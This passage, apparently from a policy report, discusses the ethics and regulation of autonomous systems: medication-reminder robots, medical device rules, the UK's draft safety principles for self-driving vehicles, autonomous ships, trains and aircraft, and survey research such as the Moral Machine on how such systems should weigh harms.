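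According to one estimate in the memorandum, 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office decided that a strict requirement for records would exclude too many of these people. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason when they decline both. This is a sensible compromise because the reasons would help show how many users lack a doctor. The state could then assess separately whether those users are better off and whether the others are worse off, instead of using one baseline for everyone.

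### A patient who refuses medication

Menon and Alexander point out that care robots may also work mainly where no human carer is available. One likely task is reminding people to take medicine, which some will refuse. The robot then needs a rule for whether to accept the refusal or try again.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed a way to derive such a rule from ethicists' judgements. Their 2006 program, MedEthEx, used three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles: autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence. It applied to cases where a patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker can either accept the decision or try to change the patient's mind.

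The Andersons described each case by scoring how far each of the two actions would satisfy or violate each duty, on a scale from −2 to +2. They then gave the program a few training cases, each labelled with the action ethicists considered right. The program searched for the simplest rule that reproduced those answers, starting with a rule that was too broad and adding conditions until it gave no wrong answers.

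Three simplified cases show how this works. In the first, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of an irrational fear of medicines. In the second, a patient who understands her prospects refuses another round of chemotherapy. In the third, a slightly confused patient refuses a vitamin tablet that would do him a little good. Suppose the ethicists would try again to persuade only the patient who refused the antibiotic.

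The rule "always try again" gives the right answer for the antibiotic but the wrong one for the chemotherapy. Adding "if the refusal is not fully autonomous" corrects that but still gives the wrong answer for the vitamin, where little is at stake, so the program also needs a condition about the consequences. MedEthEx learned to challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. The program learned this rule from four of the 18 cases that the Andersons' scoring allowed, and its answers matched the ethicists' in the other 14.

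An advantage of this method is that a nurse can read the rule and dispute it. According to Nallur, the program gave reasons for its advice, and the nurse was free to ignore both. He adds that the Andersons built it as a proof of concept and never tested it with users in a real setting.

The method assumes the ethicists agree. If half of them would accept the refusal of the antibiotic, the program has no correct answer to learn from, and a majority vote would only hide the dispute. It also assumes that patients should accept a rule because ethicists do. Patients, nurses and religious leaders might score the same case differently, and a panel from another country might give more weight to the family's wishes.

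Setting the scores also involves much of the ethical judgement. Somebody has to decide that the first patient's fear makes his refusal less than fully autonomous before the program can apply its rule. Nallur explains that the patient may not be able to foresee the consequences of refusing, but the same is true of many patients who accept treatment. A robot in a bedroom would have to make this assessment itself or ask someone, and if the score was wrong, it would take the wrong action even with a good rule. Trying again is at least mild, since the patient can refuse a second time. The rule does not support forcing treatment on him or hiding a tablet in his food.

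### When a robot should alert someone

The Andersons later applied their method to a robot that reminds people to take medicine and can notify a supervisor, usually a doctor, if they keep refusing. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The robot sends an alert only when the expected harm or lost benefit becomes serious enough. It might report a missed epilepsy tablet the same morning but never report a missed vitamin.

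This is a reasonable way to decide when to send an alert, but it does not settle who should receive the alert or what it should reveal. Suppose a man takes medicine for HIV and his daughter is his main carer. A message that names the drug would disclose a diagnosis he may never have told her about. "Please ring your father" reveals much less but may not get her to ring in time. A message to his doctor keeps the diagnosis from her, but it might go unread until Monday.

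While he is well, the user could choose who receives the robot's alerts and how they are worded. This respects his autonomy better than a standard setting, but it becomes harder to apply if he develops dementia and objects to an alert he once requested. One view is that his earlier decision should stand because he understood it. The other is that his present objection should prevail because he now feels spied on and has to live with the robot. Experts in dementia care have debated such cases for decades without settling them.

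A robot also reduces a person's privacy even before it sends any data, because it has to watch him to know whether he has swallowed a tablet. He may consent because he would rather be watched than move into a care home. That consent is real, but a developer shouldn't treat it as evidence that he doesn't mind being watched.

### What medical device regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A system that acts without such a review does not qualify for this exemption. Its manufacturer generally has to show that it is safe and effective for a stated use, and riskier systems require more evidence. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve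 a plan for future changes to the software.

The FDA authorised the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR, in 2018. It examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient, without a specialist reading the image. In the supporting trial, the system detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the rest. The FDA accepted this balance of missed cases and false alarms for one product without making it a rule for others.

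The Dutch report *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, from ICT&health, describes a dispute over whether prescribing software needs FDA authorisation. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not exempt the company from federal law. In *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), the American law firm Holland & Knight advises companies that they may have to meet FDA device requirements as well as state requirements.

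The European Union classifies medical software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent assessor, and the strictest class covers decisions that could cause death or irreversible damage. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The EU's AI Act will add duties for many of these devices, including designing them so that people can oversee them.

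In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies regulations from 2002 that derive from older European law. They allow manufacturers to self-certify some software that would need an outside assessor in the EU, and the MHRA has proposed stricter classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The agency also runs a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which it works with developers on products that don't fit the existing rules well.

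None of these regulators has a general rule for how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer, when a robot should stop questioning a refusal, or whether a daughter should learn of a missed dose. They require the manufacturer to state the device's purpose and show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Privacy and consent law limits some of the options, but two manufacturers with good evidence could both get approval even if one chose the medium screening threshold and the other chose the low one.

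## Self-driving vehicles, with ships, trains and aircraft compared

A self-driving car makes most of its ethical choices when no crash is imminent. In Patrick Lin's example, mentioned earlier, a car between a truck and a small car can keep to the centre of its lane or move slightly towards one of them.

The invented figures below cover a very large number of such passes. In this example, a collision with the truck hurts someone in the self-driving car half the time and never hurts the truck driver. A collision with the small car hurts someone in the self-driving car one time in ten and someone in the small car three times in ten.

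| | Centre of lane | Nearer the small car | Nearer the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the truck | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Collisions with the small car | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Injuries in the self-driving car | 24 | 11 | 31 |
| Injuries in the small car | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Total injuries | 36 | 29 | 34 |

Moving towards the small car causes the fewest injuries in total, but the passengers of the self-driving car get all of the benefit, and injuries in the small car rise by half. Moving towards the truck reverses who benefits and who is harmed. Lin's view that whoever operates the car should absorb most of the harm supports moving towards the truck, although this causes five more injuries overall than moving towards the small car. Staying in the centre of the lane causes the most injuries of the three, even though it looks neutral.

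Sometimes the car can avoid the choice by dropping back until it is beside neither vehicle, which delays its passengers by a few seconds. In heavy traffic there may be no room to do this. If one of the vehicles is a bicycle, the developer can use existing guidance. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. The Code gives no such distance for a small car, so the developer has to decide.

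### Unavoidable crashes and the German rule

Public debate has focused on a much rarer case, in which a car cannot stop and must hit one person or another. These dilemmas are easy to picture, and they became famous through the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked millions of people about them.

Many engineers think dilemmas about whom a car should hit are a poor guide to design. A car with enough control to select whom it hits can usually brake, and braking in a straight line is often the safest thing to do. In the dilemmas, it is also certain who is in front of the car and what each manoeuvre will do, but a real car has only estimates. It might misclassify a litter bin as a child and swerve to avoid it. Engineers can save more lives by making the car slow down beside parked vans, so that it seldom has to make such a choice.

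Defenders of the dilemmas reply that an artificial case can isolate a principle, and that a large fleet does encounter rare events. Both points are fair, but the lane example involves the same conflict between passengers and other people, and developers can measure it and will meet it every day.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission set a rule that, in an unavoidable crash, the software must not choose between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also rejected offsetting one victim against another, though it thought programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. Germany added the ban on weighing personal features to its road traffic law in 2021.

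A developer can follow most of this by leaving those features out of the car's decisions. The rule would forbid a car that always hit the smaller of two pedestrians. It doesn't settle the lane example, because the size of a car is not a personal feature. It also does little to protect pedestrians whom the sensors detect poorly, since nobody chose them as victims. People who think a car should spare a child rather than an old man will find the rule wrong in principle, but they would have to trust the car to judge ages in a fraction of a second.

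### Britain's three candidate standards

Britain has tried to set a general standard of driving. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, to review the rules for self-driving vehicles. A later consultation paper from the transport ministry, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets out the three standards that the commissions considered:

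- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and a self-driving car hits her. Under the first standard, an investigator would ask whether the car had slowed down for the parked vehicles, as a careful driver would. Under the second, the investigator would ask whether the car was to blame. Under the third, one collision would show very little, because only the overall record counts. A fleet that crashed less often than human drivers could meet the third standard even if its cars occasionally did something no sober adult would do.

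All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The 2022 joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales includes the view that all three standards were too low, and separately discusses the fair distribution of risk.

According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles*, a summary of a later consultation, the commissions concluded that the acceptable level of safety depends on how much risk the public will accept, and that ministers should decide it. This is sensible, because crash data cannot establish how much risk people ought to tolerate. But the same document forecasts a British market worth up to £42 billion by 2035, which gives ministers some reason to prefer a standard that the industry can meet soon.

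### What the 56 per cent supported

In August 2022 the government proposed the first standard, "competent and careful", and asked for views. It got 74 responses. Officials set aside five that were blank or duplicates and three with too little information to classify. Of the remaining 66, they judged 56 per cent (about 37) to be in favour, 39 per cent (about 26) against and 5 per cent (about 3) neutral.

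These percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because respondents chose to take part, the question was open-ended, and officials judged which side each answer supported. Support was 73 per cent among organisations, which implies that only about a third of individuals were in favour.

Some of the 39 per cent who opposed the proposal may not have wanted a different standard, because they understood the proposal to be more lenient than the government intended. None of the opponents thought it too strict. Across the consultation, some people wanted to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, while others doubted that the technology could match a careful driver or that matching one would reduce collisions. Both supporters and opponents asked what "competent and careful" would mean for a machine.

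The Department for Transport kept the standard. It argued that a higher one might hold back vehicles that would save lives, and that the public would not accept a lower one. Another advantage is that the courts already use the phrase to decide whether a person has driven carelessly. Past cases give examples of driving that falls below the standard, such as unsafe overtaking, but these are human mistakes, and a machine may make different ones.

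The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, as CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes. Under the Act, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles to help apply this test. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

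### The search for a definition

A call for evidence in the summer of 2025 drew 80 responses. The government's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), counts 65 organisations among the respondents, including 11 road safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers. No disability group or academic body replied.

No clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged. People mostly listed things a good driver does, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. When asked what driving above that standard would look like, many gave much the same list.

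Some respondents thought that any comparison with human drivers set too low a standard, because the public expects far more of a machine and already expects more of railways and airlines. *Safety first?*, a report by the consultancy DG Cities, found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. Another respondent feared that very cautious cars would provoke other drivers into driving aggressively.

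The Department for Transport sided with industry, partly because extra requirements would delay vehicles that might save lives. That is a serious argument if the vehicles are as safe as their developers claim. The objection that a higher standard is undefined is weaker, because "careful and competent" was undefined too.

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for one type of automated system: a careful and competent driver would be someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This would give assessors a recognisable level of skill to look for, but they would still have to decide what the equivalent skill is in a machine.

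### The ten draft principles

The draft statement of 17 June 2026 says that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt their driving to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
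8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the place where they will operate.

The tenth principle also covers the evidence developers use to compare their vehicles with human drivers. The comparison should use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The principles sound reasonable individually, but they can conflict, and the draft does not rank them. If British police told a car to drive against the traffic, as officers did during the Californian motorway fire, the eighth principle would conflict with a strict reading of the first.

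The sixth principle, which deals most directly with risk transfer, is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Elsewhere, the consultation paper includes what looks like a stricter position, that overall safety should not be improved by making any group less safe. In the earlier example of a town where self-driving cars halve road deaths but more pedestrians die, the stricter position rules out the cars. Under the wording of the principle, a manufacturer could argue that ten more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 60 fewer deaths among people in cars. The final statement should make clear which position is meant.

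The draft leaves out several subjects that respondents had raised. The Department for Transport considers one of them, the ability to drive without human monitoring, to be implicit in the rest of the draft. It prefers that other parts of the regulations cover cyber security, explainability (whether people can find out why the car acted as it did), passenger wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators and the sharing of lessons from incidents. The draft also leaves the handover from the car to a human driver to other rules.

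Keeping the statement short makes it easier to apply, and a manufacturer's cooperation with investigators has little to do with how carefully its car drives. Explainability is harder to separate from driving. If a car brakes sharply and a motorcyclist hits it from behind, judging whether the car drove carefully requires a way to find out what it had detected.

### Behaviour instead of crash figures

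Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this, mainly because small British trials will not produce enough data. It instead based the principles on behaviour that assessors can test in simulation, on a track and on the road.

In 2022, 1,711 people died on British roads while vehicles drove about 320 billion miles, or roughly one death per 190 million miles. A self-driving fleet with the same death rate would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 560 million miles without a death, so a regulator who wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a fleet was safer than average would need it to drive at least that distance with no deaths. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take about 11 years to cover it.

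The objection is weaker for less severe harm. Serious injuries are about 16 times as common as deaths, so the same thousand cars could produce comparable evidence about injuries in under a year. That would still be too late for the initial decision, because the transport secretary has to authorise the cars before they can build up such a record. It is also hard to choose a fair figure for human drivers to compare with, because crash rates differ between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

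Testing behaviour also suits the way people think about driving. The department commissioned six public workshops, where participants readily described careful driving by what drivers do and seldom mentioned statistics. They moderately supported the standard, though they often found its wording ambiguous.

### Whether careful cars make roads safer

The department infers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. It also infers that the roads will become safer, because the average driver is worse. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The inference is plausible, but it can fail in at least three ways.

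A driving test may not show how a self-driving car will behave in traffic. An examiner can assume that a human learner can tell a child from a carrier bag and will recognise a flooded road she has never seen before. A machine can perform the same manoeuvres perfectly without that general knowledge. Assessors therefore have to test it in many more unusual situations than they would a person, and they will still miss some.

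Even a well-tested self-driving car will make mistakes, and every car running the same software may make the same one. A thousand careful human drivers would seldom all misread the same temporary road sign on the same morning. Waymo's robotaxis together blocked the streets during the San Francisco power cut, although each car's behaviour was defensible on its own.

Self-driving cars can also change how much people travel. Suppose human drivers in a city cover 10 billion miles a year and cause 10,000 injuries, and self-driving cars cause 40 per cent fewer per mile. If they replace a tenth of the human mileage, injuries fall to 9,600. But if cheap rides also add another billion miles, from people who used to take the bus or stay at home, those miles cause 600 injuries and the total rises to 10,200. The self-driving cars would be safer than the average driver and meet the first aim of the Act,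 but the second aim, safer roads overall, would fail.

The government can reasonably allow cars onto the road on the basis of their behaviour, provided that it then compares their behaviour scores with their crash rates. If cars with high scores crash no less often than cars with low ones, the test is measuring the wrong things. The Act already requires the transport secretary to report each year on how the vehicles perform, and the government could make this comparison in that report.

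### Waymo's safety record

The British consultation paper relies on American figures, most of them from Waymo. In peer-reviewed research covering 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025, the company reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. There were 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the reduction was 82 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using data that Waymo supplied, found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury.

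Waymo has since published results for 127 million miles driven up to September 2025, reporting a reduction of about 90 per cent in serious-injury crashes. A reduction this large, sustained as the mileage more than doubled, is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than ordinary drivers where they operate.

The figures support a more limited conclusion about deaths, because Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles and human drivers would have been involved in only one or two fatal crashes over either distance. The comparison is also mainly with ordinary drivers, whereas the British standard refers to careful ones. Waymo has tried to address this by comparing its software with a model of a driver who is never distracted or tired. In 2022 the company reported that, in simulations based on real fatal crashes, its software avoided 75 per cent of the collisions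 and the modelled driver avoided 62.5 per cent. This comparison is closer to the right test, but Waymo designed the model and ran the simulations.

The Department for Transport acknowledges that results from one operator may not apply to others or to Britain. Another company's car might pass the same behavioural test and still have a much worse record. The London Assembly Transport Committee, made up of elected members who scrutinise the capital's transport, was more doubtful in its report *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). It was not convinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets, and it heard San Francisco's former transport director question the companies' claims.

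### The UN regulation

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same standard as Britain. It requires automated driving to be at least as safe as that of "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would also need a safety management system, a structured safety case and a way to monitor vehicles in use, and assessors would examine the quality of their tests. Together these measures are meant to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

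In June 2026 the Department for Transport still described the regulation as awaiting adoption and expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. The department wants Britain to follow it because common rules let manufacturers sell the same vehicle in many countries. Under common rules, though, a government whose citizens wanted a higher standard, or a stricter rule about risks to pedestrians, would have to weigh that against slower access to the vehicles.

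### After the consultation closed

The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In responses published since then, organisations mostly support the draft but want it to be more precise. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, an association of transport technology companies, calls the draft a sensible foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), techUK, a trade body for the technology industry, backs both the standard and the use of behaviours. It wants further guidance and asks the government to publish a map showing where the regulations deal with each subject that the statement omits.

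The law firm Stewarts focused on people outside the car. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne explain that the sixth principle requires vehicles only to "seek to" minimise risk, and that the firm would require active steps to do so. They also think that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver. The phrase would also be hard to test, since it doesn't say how much room or time a car should give someone who is slow to cross.

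The department is now analysing the responses. Lightwood (2026), a transport minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement would come before it for approval in 2027. techUK expects a further consultation, on the rest of the regulations, around the turn of the year.

Companies have not waited for the final text. By November 2026 customers in London could ride in a small fleet of cars from the British company Wayve, with a licensed driver on board, and Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu were preparing services, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Answer 65 driverless car questions before industry takes shape*. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had called for a cap on the number of robotaxis.

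National and local government may want different things from the same car. The national government issues permits for driverless passenger services, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants that authority to consider congestion, delays to buses, passengers who are assaulted or fall ill, and the livelihoods of private hire drivers. It also points out that the vehicles on trial cannot take wheelchairs and would have no driver to help people get in. A car could meet all ten national principles and still be unusable for someone in a wheelchair. techUK agrees that disabled people should help design the services, but argues that the committee dwells on potential risks and gives too little weight to existing safeguards and the benefits for people who cannot drive.

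### Ships

Designers of autonomous ships can start from the international collision regulations of 1972, which set out in detail what a ship must do when it overtakes another, meets one head-on or crosses its path. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side normally keeps clear and the other holds its course. Engineers can turn much of this into software. But the regulations also require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and seafarers are expected to depart from the rules when that is necessary to avoid immediate danger, so someone has to decide when a machine may do the same.

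The duty to rescue is harder to transfer to a machine. International law requires a ship's master to help people in distress at sea unless doing so would seriously endanger the ship or those aboard. A cargo ship without a crew could report a sinking boat, stay nearby and perhaps release a life raft, but it could not pull an exhausted swimmer out of the water. If many ships sailed without crews, people in small boats would lose rescuers they have long depended on. Requiring every ship to carry rescue equipment that works without a crew would reduce this loss, but shipowners would be paying to protect people who get no benefit from the voyage. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in 2026 and to have a mandatory one in force in 2032.

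### Trains

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s with little ethical controversy. The track fixes the train's route, signals keep trains apart, and on many lines platform-edge doors keep people off the rails. A train cannot swerve into one person to save another. Designers have removed most of the hard choices by controlling the surroundings, so many of these trains are more like factory robots than self-driving cars.

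Some choices remain, such as whether to brake hard for a person on the track when doing so may throw standing passengers to the floor. A train with a fire on board is usually safer at the next station than stopped in a tunnel, so "stop when something is wrong" would be a bad rule for trains. The difficulties are greater on ordinary railways with level crossings and trespassers, where the operator has much less control over what the train will meet.

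### Aircraft

Aviation shows how an agreed rule can settle conflicts between a person and a machine. Airliners carry a system that detects another aircraft on a collision course and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while the system was telling them to climb. They obeyed the controller, while the other crew followed their own system and also descended. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the system when it conflicts with the controller. Either might be right on a given occasion, but everyone is safer if both crews know which one to obey.

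Aviation also has stricter numerical targets than road transport. Designers of large airliners must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft is expected to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. They can calculate this for parts whose failures they understand, but the method works poorly for software that has learned from examples.

Emergency landing systems for small planes are easier to justify. If the only pilot collapses, the system chooses an airport and lands the plane, which nobody else aboard can do. A pilotless air taxi that loses power over a city is a much harder case. Steering for a busy park might save the passengers but kill people on the ground, who never agreed to the flight and gain nothing from it. Planners can keep air taxis on routes with empty places to land, just as the self-driving car can drop back from the truck, but a direct route over houses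 will be quicker and cheaper.

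## Why people disagree about how a system should behave

People who object to a failing air taxi steering for a busy park may have different reasons. One may think nobody below would have time to escape. Another may think it wrong to endanger bystanders who never agreed to the flight, even if most would escape. A trial showing that people can clear a park in ten seconds would answer the first objection but not the second.

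### What people disagree about

Some disputes are about facts, such as which of two designs would harm fewer people. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares ways for a self-driving car to plan its path. When the car accepted 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk to itself, the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Someone who assumed that protecting cyclists would put passengers in much more danger might change her mind on seeing these figures. The risks were calculated, so crash records could still show that the figures are wrong. The percentages alone also don't show whether total risk falls, since an 8 per cent rise in a large risk can outweigh a 20 per cent cut in a small one, but engineers can work that out too.

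Other disputes are about how to weigh shared values. Nallur asks whether a rescue system should go first to a wounded adult with a better chance of recovery, or to children whatever their condition. Nearly everyone values both saving lives and protecting children, but medical data can't settle how far one should give way to the other. People can often compromise, though, for example by sending the system to the children first unless the adult's chance of recovery is at least twice as good.

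Researchers can measure such priorities by having people choose between systems. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China each imagined a medical, financial or educational situation and made 11 choices between pairs of AI systems with different traits. This can reveal more than asking whether fairness matters, since nearly everyone would say it does.

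Compromise is harder when people disagree about basic moral principles. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person will not change her mind just because the machine's error rate has halved. Argument sometimes changes such beliefs, but usually slowly. People with different principles can still agree on how a system should behave. For example, someone who objects to machines deciding to kill people and a colleague who worries only about mistakes could both support limiting an autonomous weapon to shooting down incoming missiles.

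People may also agree on a phrase but mean different things by it, as happened with "careful and competent" driving in Britain. Suppose a nurse and a developer agree that a robot should report any "serious" refusal of medicine. The nurse means any refusal she would record in the patient's notes, and the developer means one that threatens the patient's life. They could discover this difference by going through twenty sample cases together. If they still want different alerts once they understand each other, they also disagree about values.

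People can also accept a decision but object to who made it. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports two experiments, one on a choice between a single pedestrian and two others, and one on a choice between the driver and two pedestrians. Participants judged decisions less permissible overall when an AI made them than when a human driver did, and thought that human drivers should keep the authority to decide. A better crash rule would not satisfy someone who holds this view, although a fair procedure for choosing the rule might. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) identifies three groups with their own reasons for wanting a machine to behave ethically: its designers, its users and society's regulators. A pedestrian belongs to none of these groups and has to rely on the regulators to represent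 her.

Sometimes nobody has a settled view because nobody has faced the situation. Before San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, few people had probably thought about how a fleet of robotaxis should drive through a city when its traffic lights are out. A survey would mostly have collected guesses. Trials, simulations and experience help people form a view, but somebody has to choose the machine's first behaviour before people have much of that experience.

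### What the Moral Machine found

The largest survey of opinion on these questions is the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Most went through these dilemmas in sets of 13.

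The site varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Because several factors changed at once, the researchers could use conjoint analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The figure for age implies that people spared the younger characters in about three of every four choices between young and old. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

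Nearly 493,000 visitors also gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion. These characteristics had little effect on their choices, and no group that the researchers compared reversed any of the nine preferences.

Answers varied more between countries. The 130 countries with at least 100 participants fell into three clusters when grouped by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French links. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and strongest in the Southern one. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

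*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists preference scores for four countries, where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest.

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

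Japan's zero means that Japanese visitors had the weakest preference on the list for saving more people, not that they had no such preference. The paper applies these scores to serious but non-fatal dilemmas for social robots. That is doubtful, because someone who would spare a child from a car might still want a robot at a clinic to help people in the order they arrived.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

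The same person can also hold one view as a citizen and another as a customer. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online studies of between 182 and 451 Americans each. In one study, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

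Participants were much less keen to own a car that minimised deaths than one that protected its passengers. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying was 19 on a 100-point scale for the first and 50 for the second. Making the rule compulsory did not increase their interest, as the median was 21 for a car that the government required to minimise deaths and 59 for an unregulated car. On average, participants also opposed laws that would force cars to sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths.

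Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which each person would benefit if everyone else's car minimised deaths while their own protected them. A law requiring all cars to minimise deaths, even by sacrificing their passengers, might solve the problem, but it could also lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the law would prevent ten more each year. If the law delayed the cars by a year, it would take a century to make up the loss.

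That delay is speculative. The participants were imagining a product that nobody could buy in 2015, and the researchers did not expect opinion to stay fixed. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. Someone hailing a robotaxi also makes a different decision from someone buying a family car, and may never ask what the robotaxi would do in a crash.

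### Letting people choose equality

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a feature such as age should be ignored. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered, with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should save, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

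Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment when the choice was between children and elderly people. Equality was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. In a separate study of 993 Americans, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considered factors such as the number of victims to one that also considered the victims' age, sex and status.

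Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The overall results might have revealed a racial bias, but they would hardly have shown that people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. Two mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They wrote that it would have been just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording of the equality option in another study, and support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Even so, 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore sex.

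The reply also used unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who had set a slider for each factor and could choose the middle to show no preference. Most still favoured the young, but the most common setting for social status was equal treatment. These answers are better evidence than the forced choices, although each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, which may have influenced the final setting.

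Both teams have evidence that people want cars to save more lives and don't want them to favour the rich. Their findings on age differ, and people's answers seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Awad and colleagues allow that people's preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled, which would explain why a change of wording changes them so much. A manufacturer would be unwise to build a preference for the young into a car based on these findings.

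### Recent surveys of other groups and other fields

Similar tensions appear in medicine. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* asked people in North America and Europe how to share out scarce medical resources. Like expert ethicists, they preferred procedures that do the most good overall. Their ratings of the procedures' fairness were more mixed, because they were trying to satisfy conflicting principles.

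People's preferences also depend on how a machine affects them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes focus groups in which drivers, pedestrians and disabled road users disagreed about the principles that should govern self-driving vehicles. The pedestrians stressed equity and wanted the vehicles to form part of public transport. A national average could easily miss these differences, because if most people drive, it would mostly reflect what drivers want.

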